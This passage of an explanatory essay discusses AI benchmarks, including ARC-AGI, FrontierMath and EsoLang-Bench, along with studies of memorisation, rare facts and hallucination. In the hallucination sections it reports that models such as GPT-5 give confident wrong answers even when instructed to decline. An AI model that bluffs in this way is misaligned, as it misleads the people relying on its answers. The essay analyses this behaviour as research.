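| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers the rule of a grid puzzle; takes a person about 30 seconds | About 20% for the 2020 competition winner | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several steps to each rule; about 5 minutes | 0% to 1.3% for several leading models | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.1% to 0.5% | 100% |

The right-hand column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the early scores for the second version from eWeek.

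The first version of the ARC test lasted about five years. The winning program in 2020 used brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), this technique could have scored 49% as early as 2020, so about half the puzzles did not require much intelligence. Language models did badly regardless of size, and as late as March 2026 those that answered without intermediate steps still did. Reasoning models were the first language models to do well. ARC Prize (2025) describes its test as the only one that detected when AI moved "beyond pure memorization" in late 2024.

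On the second version of the ARC puzzles, leading models went from nearly zero to 37.6% in nine months. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 achieved that score in December 2025 at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. The firm Poetiq reached 54% at $30 per puzzle with a program that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A team from Nvidia won that year's competition, which limited entrants' computing power, with a score of 24%. Their network had only 4 billion parameters. They trained it first on artificial puzzles and then on each new puzzle's examples. Their score is good for such a small network, and it suggests that practice on similar puzzles helps a model somewhat.

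ARC Prize suspects that large models have had such practice too. It sends the puzzles as grids of numbers, and its prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet in its reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colour code ARC puzzles use. The model evidently recognised the format. It could have learned it from the public puzzles and their colour code, which have been on the web since 2019, so this does not show that Google trained it on millions of invented puzzles. But because the model recognised the format, 95.8% can't be treated as a score on unfamiliar problems.

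### Games without instructions

For the third version, ARC Prize set up a small game studio. Each game runs on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell. The designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and give no instructions on how to win.

The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player sees only coloured shapes and has to press keys to learn which shape responds, which ones block the way and which are dangerous. ARC Prize watched GPT-6 Astra play it in a setting that let the model write and run its own programs. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added rules for fighting the guards, then a model of how the patrols move. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened.

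The scoring rewards quick learning. For each level that a player finishes,

level score = (actions a typical successful person needed / actions the player needed)²

with a small bonus at most for beating the human figure. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, finishing only the easy first one as efficiently as people do earns 1/15 of the marks, or about 7%, so the 0.1% to 0.5% that leading models averaged at launch means that they rarely managed even that. A middling average is harder to interpret. A model would get about 63% if it finished everything with 26% more actions than people, and also if it matched people on some games and failed completely on others.

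ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. It gave each game to ten members of the public and kept the game if at least two finished it at the first attempt, so the 100% figure does not mean that an ordinary person solves every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

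Scores rose quickly over the summer of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, and it translated some of them into algebra. In September, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model.

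### Why Astra has two scores

A language model keeps no memory of earlier requests, so each new request from the harness has to include whatever information the model needs about the game so far. ARC Prize's original harness sent the record of moves and the model's visible replies, but not the private reasoning the model had produced before each reply. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

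OpenAI objected to this in July. Its researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings from the company's own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly.

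By September ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's results on the semi-private games, which companies do not get to see in advance, were as follows:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
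| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage did this too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large rise.

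TNW also notes that Astra with no extra reasoning on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. Keeping track of the game evidently mattered more than reasoning hard about each move. On the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no private reasoning than with a little, which may have the same cause. Without private reasoning, the model may reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

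A harness can add 37 points to a model's score, and in some cases most of the credit belongs to the harness. A team at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 using a few of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another game. ARC Prize took this as a sign that people had put their own strategies into the software. The Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games. It lets the model keep its train of thought, as ARC Prize's human testers kept theirs, so it is a fairer basis for comparing Astra with people. On that harness, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to separate people from AI.

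The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. It also tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Astra often can, but its 62.7% score shows that its ability to learn new games still depends a good deal on how developers manage its memory.

Both scores would mean less if OpenAI had trained Astra on large numbers of similar games. A program can check whether a player has won, so the loop that ARC Prize describes for grid puzzles would also work for games. ARC Prize tried to guard against this by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones, so that training on imitations of the public games would help less, but it cannot see what a company does in training. By November 2026 its results page also listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and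 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Competitors often catch up this fast, so the speed alone is not evidence that they trained on similar games. Some of the rise may also come from the harness, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness.

Lower on the same results page, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. If their success on the puzzles came from a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, they should have done better on the games. The games also make other demands, such as keeping track of hundreds of moves, so the gap does not prove that the two models had simply practised grid puzzles. But it is a good reason to give little weight to high scores on the older versions of the benchmark.

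Astra's result is better evidence of generality than anything earlier in the series, because the private games are new, the rules are unstated and people played the same games. Astra cost about $340 per game to run, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18. But each game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize accepts that the games do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". For its next tests, it is looking at open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

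### Mathematics that nobody has published

Mathematics problems can be unfamiliar in a different way. A new problem may use old ideas, but a model has no worked solution to copy.

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI collects from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model solved 42 of the 43 problems in the current version, or 98%. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath set. Some of the early failures may have been due to those errors, but they cannot account for most of the rise.

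Existing techniques are enough to solve every Tier 4 problem, because each has an author who knows the answer. Open problems may need new techniques. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that a fixed-budget run on 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős solved two of them. The drop from 98% on Tier 4 to 3% on these problems does not show that ability collapses on problems unlike the training data, because the open problems are also much harder. Most professional mathematicians would solve none of the 68, so the two solutions are more important evidence on this question than the failures.

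A model can reuse known methods on an open problem, just as the models that Ruis and colleagues studied reused methods for finding slopes. Proofs often combine known techniques in new ways, and mathematicians would call many such proofs original. A solved Erdős problem therefore rules out only the strong form of the coverage explanation, in which the training data must contain something close to the whole problem. It doesn't show how well a model would do where the literature offers few techniques to combine.

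ARC Prize argued in spring 2026 that reasoning models succeed in any field where their training data includes enough material and there is an exact way to check their answers. Mathematics meets both conditions better than almost any other subject, so success there may not carry over to other fields.

OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks that had defeated specialists. The conjecture is that if no single link holds a network together, you can always choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Yet in July 2026 the same model learned simple games less efficiently than the average person. With the settings OpenAI recommends, it scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, below the company's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. Five weeks after OpenAI published those figures, Astra was learning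 such games in fewer moves than most people.

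## Rare facts: why they matter in training and how well models know them

GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trying things, but nobody can work out the year an obscure bridge opened. A model either saw that fact in training or has to guess. Rare facts are therefore a good test of whether models themselves depend little on long-tail data, beyond the savings developers make on labels. Some theory and experiments suggest that models owe part of their ability to rare items, so this section first looks at what those items do during training.

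### Why the best learner memorises single examples

Neural networks that recognise images usually get 95% to 100% of their training examples right, even when they get only 50% to 80% of new ones right. They must be memorising oddities and mislabelled pictures as well as learning patterns. In traditional theory, this is a fault called overfitting, and designers should make a learner ignore oddities. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a reason why ignoring them can be a mistake.

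He starts from the fact that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subgroups, such as different species photographed from different angles, close up or against the sky. A learner often can't label a subgroup correctly until it has seen an example of it. In any training set, some subgroups will appear exactly once. A few of these are only moderately rare and will probably appear again after training, while others are so rare that the learner will never see them again. The learner can't tell the two kinds apart from one example, so to get the moderately rare ones right, it has to memorise the extremely rare ones too.

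Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a learner's 1,000 training photographs are each the only example of their subgroup. Fifty come from subgroups that each make up one in 1,000 of all photographs, and fifty from subgroups that each make up one in a million. Memorising the first fifty can raise accuracy on new photographs by up to 50 × 0.1%, or five percentage points. Memorising the other fifty adds almost nothing but does no harm. A learner that ignores all one-off examples misses the gain from the first fifty.

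Feldman's example uses 50,000 training pictures, 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and ten equally common classes. About 17% of the training pictures are the only ones from their subgroups. Even the best possible learner gets about 15% of new pictures wrong, because some subgroups never appeared in training. A learner that doesn't memorise the one-off pictures gets about 22% wrong.

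He also gives memorisation an exact meaning. For a training example i,

memorisation of i = P(right on i after training with i) − P(right on i after training without i)

If the difference is large, the learner could not have worked out the label from the rest of the data. The argument's main assumption is that rare cases cannot be inferred from common ones. Where they can be, a learner need not memorise them, so the argument is strongest for arbitrary labels and weakest for labels that follow rules. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how well such theories apply to typical datasets.

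Feldman cites some experimental support from training methods that protect people's privacy by preventing a network from memorising any single example. On a set of house-number photographs, one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same network with ordinary training. These methods also add random noise, so the loss of memorisation may not explain the whole gap. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's idea, arguing that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

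Critics often cite memorisation as evidence against intelligence. If Feldman is right, a model can memorise a great deal and still learn as well as its data allow.

### Rare items and learning from the prompt

In-context learning seems like the opposite of memorisation, since it leaves the model's weights as they were. Yet it too may depend on rare items. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked why language models have this ability when nobody designs their training to produce it. (The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models.)

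Researchers trained small transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight pictures of characters, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth picture whose label the network had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight, so the network could either recall its label from earlier training or copy it from earlier in the sequence.

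Chan and colleagues then tested the two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the network four examples each of two characters it had never seen, randomly labelled 0 and 1, so guessing would be right half the time. To test memory, they showed a familiar character whose label did not appear in the sequence.

In-context learning emerged only when the data were bursty and contained many characters, each fairly rare. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved it, and so did a further increase to 12,800, made by rotating and flipping the pictures. As in-context learning improved, memory of the labels from training got worse. This makes sense because a network trained constantly on the same 100 characters can remember their labels, whereas one trained on thousands of characters, each appearing rarely but in clusters, does better by using the examples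 in its context. Recurrent networks, an older design, never learned in-context learning from the same data.

In these first experiments, no network had both abilities. Both appeared when character frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies in natural languages roughly do. The network then memorised the labels of the ten most common characters and used earlier examples in its input to label new ones. No network memorised the rare characters, however skewed the frequencies were.

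These small networks do the simplest kind of in-context learning, matching a picture to a label. There is also some evidence from real language models. *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (2023) searched for the pre-training passages that most helped a language model learn from examples in its prompt. Those passages were no closer in topic to the test tasks than other text, but they contained a larger share of rare words and word pieces.

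Chan and colleagues take the model's success on new characters as evidence against the view that models merely draw on examples from training. The task itself was familiar, however, because most training sequences had rewarded the network for matching a picture to an earlier one. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that in-context learning generally depends on training in this way. A model trained on text from many kinds of source predicts better if it works out from the context which kind it is reading, so ordinary pre-training leads to in-context learning. Their account is a mild version of the coverage explanation, in which how well a model learns any task in context depends mathematically on the mix of tasks in its pre-training data.

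If these results carry over to large models, they make the early-form claim look rather odd. Developers can adapt a model with a handful of examples partly because its pre-training text was full of names, terms and topics that each came up rarely and in clusters. Rare data in pre-training may therefore be one reason application developers no longer need rare data of their own.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

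Researchers began to measure what language models know about rare things in 2022. The scores are now out of date, but the method is still instructive. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied how many times a model has to read about a fact before it can answer a question about it. They chose models with public training data, such as BLOOM, whose largest version has 176 billion parameters.

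For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers' software matched names in the training text to entries in a database and counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text this way took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The count is rough because a document can mention both names without answering the question. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% were somewhat relevant.

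The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of the quiz questions that had about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000, an average gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

Questions about rare facts might be harder in themselves, so Kandpal and colleagues checked how well human annotators answered the questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. This shows that the questions about rare facts were not harder to understand, but it doesn't show that people would have known the answers without the text.

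They also tested whether the documents caused the difference. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web text, then removed every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had got most of those wrong.

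Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured rarity more simply, by the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 least popular of their 14,000 questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and a version of GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models did much better only on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that size helped slightly on rare questions. They estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people who have the relevant text to read.

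Adding a relevant Wikipedia passage to the prompt worked far better. With passages found by software, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on those 4,000 questions. On popular subjects, a misleading passage sometimes caused a large model to miss questions it could answer correctly without one. Looking things up has since become routine. According to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), frontier models get nearly perfect scores on its short factual questions once they can use tools, so the test is useful only for measuring what a model has stored.

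### What frontier models know

Later models recall far more rare facts. Bojie Li, a researcher at Pine AI, has for years asked new models about the Hackergame, an annual hacking contest organised by his university's Linux club. Its challenges have idiosyncratic Chinese titles. Li (2026) recounts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that in May 2024 GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the titles. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from 2023.

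The largest models may now have stored nearly everything in Wikipedia, even if they can't always recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, testing storage and recall separately. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and checked whether it could supply the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first concert, and which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

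GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26% to 34%, and with reasoning 11% to 12%. Part of this difference comes from the definitions. A model passed the storage test if it succeeded at either of two tasks that included the passage, but it passed the recall test only if it could answer all four questions. That doesn't affect the comparison between common and rare facts, since the same definitions apply to both:

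| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, out of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with reasoning, out of those stored | about 96% | about 83% |

This model stores rare facts almost as often as common ones but has much more trouble recalling the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue, which often comes back with more thought. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored.

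*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found something similar with 1,094 questions that each have several documented answers about an obscure subject. The three strongest models gave at least one correct answer more than 97% of the time, but they often left others out. Among open models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave the complete set 5% of the time on average, and the best model with over a trillion parameters did so 52% of the time.

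Calderon and colleagues admit that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. Li's 1,400 questions extend to much rarer ones. Some of the hardest require a model to name the field of a computer scientist whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, along with one real paper, system, employer or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not do this reliably.

Li found that accuracy on his questions rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among 93 open models. He argues that this is because storing an arbitrary fact takes a minimum amount of space, whatever the method. For example, a university founded between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible founding years, so storing the correct one takes about nine bits.

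Among models of equal size, newer ones did no better on Li's questions than older ones. Yet the size a model needs for a given score on standard benchmarks has been halving roughly every three and a half months. Factual knowledge and reasoning therefore seem to be separate abilities. However, Li asks his questions directly, so models may have stored some of the facts they failed to recall.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, found the same separation between factual reliability and general ability when they tested 36 models on 6,000 expert-level questions from law, medicine, software and other fields. Llama 3.1 405B, a large and by then rather old model, was more reliable on facts than several newer models that beat it on general ability. The best accuracy was 39%, partly because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that were difficult for the leading models.

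The instructions told the models to answer only if they were confident, and said that declining was better than being wrong. GPT-5, which tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, still gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions, or 81% of those it did not get right. On an index that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8 out of 100, and only three models scored above zero.

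### The bound on facts that appear once

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. The paper, which has three authors from OpenAI, proves that a model straight after pre-training (a "base model") will make a predictable share of such errors.

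The proof builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose you are catching butterflies and want to know how likely the next one is to be of a species you haven't caught yet. Turing's estimate is the share of your catch that belongs to species you have caught only once. If 20 of your 100 butterflies are the only ones of their species in your catch, the chance is about 20%.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. By the same reasoning, about 20% of further statements of the same kind would be about people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. A base model learns to produce text like its training text, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will also belong to such people. It has no information about these birthdays and will guess the right date about one time in 365,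 so about 20% of the dates it gives will be wrong.

The facts that appear once only indicate how many facts are missing from the training data. A model could memorise every birthday that appears once and still get 20% of its birthday statements wrong, because the errors concern people who don't appear at all. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the 100 million statements covered 40 million people, the 20 million who appeared once would be half of the people but still 20% of the statements.

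The exact result is that, with 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. In the example, the second term is 0.5% and the third is 1.5%, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 90% and the bound would be uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some learning method achieves an error rate of about s with δ = 0, so in large collections the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

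The result rests on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so that no pattern in the data helps to predict them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, note that there is no such statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, or about facts that tend to appear more than once.
- The training text contains no errors, and people ask about the same things that the text covers. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where this is false.
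- The model is calibrated. Roughly, it assigns high probability to statements about as often as such statements really occur, as a good weather forecaster's predictions of rain match how often it rains. Pre-training pushes models towards this, and later stages of training can push them away from it.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the idea on very simple language models that predict each word from the few before it. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training text. Giving extra weight to about 6% of that text made the models less calibrated, but hallucination fell by half in some cases.

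A model that answers "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday was not in its training data makes no errors of this kind, because that answer is never false. Such a model no longer imitates its training text, so it is not calibrated in the relevant sense and the bound doesn't rule it out. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of false statements in finished models mostly to the way people grade them. If a model knows 80% of the birthdays it is asked for, it will score 80% by abstaining on the rest and about 80.05% by guessing. Guessing adds only 0.05 points to the score but makes about a fifth of the answers false. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes announcing a penalty for wrong answers, such as nine points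 lost for a wrong answer and one gained for a right answer. Answering would then raise the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

This account convincingly explains why developers might train models to bluff, but it explains less well why GPT-5 guessed so often in Jackson and colleagues' test, where the instructions discouraged guessing. The habit may have been too strong for an instruction to override, or the model may have been unable to tell what it didn't know.

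### Ignorance and general intelligence

Not knowing rare facts is poor evidence against general intelligence. The bound applies to any learner, however intelligent, and most people don't know the founding year of a small museum in another country. Such gaps would not count against a model under Chen and colleagues' definition or Chollet's formula.

Knowing rare facts is poor evidence of general intelligence. An encyclopaedia contains more of them than any person knows. If Li is right that obscure knowledge depends on a model's size while reasoning improves at a fixed size, then listing the titles from an obscure contest shows that a model is large and that its developers collected a lot of text. People who are impressed by the range of a chatbot's knowledge are partly responding to its size and training data.

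In practice, however, knowledge and ability are not completely separate. Even a model with a search tool needs some specialist knowledge because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search for the answer efficiently.

Bluffing counts against a model more than ignorance does. A competent adult who doesn't know a stranger's birthday usually says so, and a system that cannot tell its knowledge from its guesses lacks an ability that people use in almost every task. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, invented facts also count against a system. Kalai and colleagues answer that people also bluff in exams, and that they learn to admit uncertainty elsewhere because mistakes there have bad consequences for them. If so, developers could reduce this weakness by changing what they reward models for.

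It would also matter if models needed many more exposures than people to learn a fact. BLOOM correctly answered only a quarter of the questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training data, and perhaps three or four of those documents contained the answer. Someone who had read three or four accounts of Dante's birth in Florence would probably remember where he was born. But that person would not also have read hundreds of billions of other words, and 2026 models retain much more than BLOOM did. A fair test would show people and a current model the same invented facts the same number of times, mixed into the same amount of other reading, and question both later.

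## Rare skills: what models can do where examples are scarce

A programmer who can sort a list in one language can usually do it in another after reading the manual. Large models should be able to do this too if they have a general ability, but a manual should help them much less if their skill depends on how well their training data covers the language.

Programming languages suit this test because a computer can check whether a program works, and the amount of public code in a language roughly indicates how much of it a model has read. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which are strange by design. Each can in principle compute anything Python can.

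| Language | How it works | Public repositories | Times fewer than Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | about 340 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | about 5,500 |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that runs in four directions | 86 | about 8,000 |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | about 27,000 |
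| Shakespeare | Programs take the form of plays | 11 | about 62,000 |

The counts are rough and include only GitHub projects that their owners tagged with the language's name. In March 2026 the *EsoLang-Bench* project page put the shortage at 5,000 to 100,000 times, and the May revision lowered it to the figures above.

### One sum in two languages

One of the easy problems asks for a program that reads two whole numbers from a line and prints their sum. Given "5 7" it should print 12, and given "-3 10" it should print 7. In Python this takes one line:

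`a, b = input().split(); print(int(a) + int(b))`

Brainfuck has no numbers in this sense. It has a row of cells, each holding a value from 0 to 255, and a pointer to one of them. Its commands move the pointer, add or subtract one, read or print a single character, and repeat a stretch of code until a cell reaches zero. Input arrives as character codes, so the digit 5 is read as 53. One of the six tests is 999 + 1, and neither 999 nor 1000 fits in a cell. The program therefore has to read the digits one at a time, find the space between the numbers, check for minus signs, store each digit in its own cell, carry from one digit to the next, and convert the result back into characters.

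Sharma and Chopra print one model's first attempt, an eleven-symbol Brainfuck program that reads two characters, adds their codes and prints the character with the resulting code. Given "5 7", it would add 53 (the code for 5) to 32 (the code for the space) and print U. The interpreter messages printed beside the program don't match what it would do, so the example is better as an illustration than as a record. The model can plainly add, but it fails to write a correct program for addition in Brainfuck.

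### The scores

Sharma and Chopra tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included a manual for the language, so "zero-shot" means a manual and no solved examples. A few-shot version added three solved programs. Three further versions let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing the result of running it in an interpreter. A problem counted as solved only if the program passed all six tests.

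The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The best score in an esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine problems, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 with feedback from the interpreter. Every problem solved in the esoteric languages came from the easiest of four tiers. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, even with eight tries at each.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98 the programs usually ran, and wrong answers were the most common error. In Whitespace the programs never ran, because the models kept adding visible characters, such as an English preamble, even when told to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks.

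Sharma and Chopra report that the solved examples raised scores by 0.8 points on average. Averaging the results in their table gives a gain closer to 0.3 points, most of it from GPT-5.4's improvement in Befunge-98. Either way, the gain is tiny. They state in the main text that the examples reveal no answers to the test problems, but their appendix lists three of the 80 test problems among the examples, including "Sum Two Integers". If the appendix is right, a model could have scored 3.8% in each language by copying those three programs from its prompt, yet no model managed to copy even one in Whitespace.

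The March project page concluded that current models' code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". The May revision is more cautious and discusses how well models generalise to languages outside their training distribution.

### Scarce, or only awkward?

One objection is that these languages are deliberately hard, so low scores need not mean that a model has memorised Python. Most working programmers would also do badly without practice. Sharma and Chopra give no human scores, but one of them wrote correct programs for most of the problems using only the manuals and an interpreter, which shows that the task is possible. That person could presumably test a program as often as necessary, while the models had at most five revisions.

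Their reply to the objection takes up an appendix. They point to far harder things that AI systems have done:

- Two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.
- AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years.
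- A system built on Gemini went through 700 of Erdős's problems that a database listed as open. It produced five apparently new solutions and found eight others already in print.

They argue that if models can do all this, difficulty alone cannot reduce scores to single digits across a whole benchmark. They add that models do well in Rust, which is less common than Python. They also cite a test of recognising convex functions, where scores fell gradually as the formulas became more deeply nested.

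Critics object that Brainfuck makes even a simple task such as adding two numbers hard, and most of this reply doesn't address that. Olympiad problems are hard because of their mathematics, not their notation, so an olympiad medal is no evidence on the point. The comparison with Rust is more relevant, but Rust's designers wanted people to be able to use it. Sharma and Chopra themselves give two reasons why the benchmark is hard, scarce data and exotic syntax, and call the syntax the more important one, which concedes much of the objection.

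The models' results also do not consistently follow Sharma and Chopra's repository counts. Brainfuck has about 24 times as many repositories as Befunge-98, yet the models did better in Befunge-98. One likely reason is that Befunge-98 can read a whole number with a single command. Whitespace also has more repositories than Befunge-98, although Sharma and Chopra group it with the scarcer languages when they explain why the models scored zero in it.

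They accept that only an experiment could establish the cause. Someone would have to invent a small language as complex as an existing one and train models on different amounts of it.

Until someone does that, the next best option is a language that is rare but not designed to be difficult. Physicists use one called FORM to handle very long formulas. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, without documentation, models with up to 756 billion parameters wrote no valid FORM program on two sets of tasks that depend on idioms peculiar to the language. On a third set, made up of self-contained problems close to ordinary symbolic programming, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4 Flash 37.5%.

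This fits both explanations fairly well. Like a person without a manual, the models carried over what FORM shares with other languages but did not know what is specific to it. The paper infers from the zeros that FORM hardly appears in the training data. That is plausible, but the same zeros cannot also be independent evidence of how rarity affects performance.

### The same model with tools

The limits of the test mattered even more than the choice of languages. Sharma and Chopra capped each response at 32,000 tokens and gave the models no tools. A few months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) lifted most of these restrictions. They gave the same problems to six coding agents, which are models inside a harness that lets them edit files and run commands. Each agent worked through a language's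 80 problems in one session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It had a short reference card, could test its programs as often as it liked, and could submit three answers per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

GPT-5.4 took part in both studies:

| Language | GPT-5.4, manual only | GPT-5.4, up to five revisions | GPT-5.4 as a coding agent |
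|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

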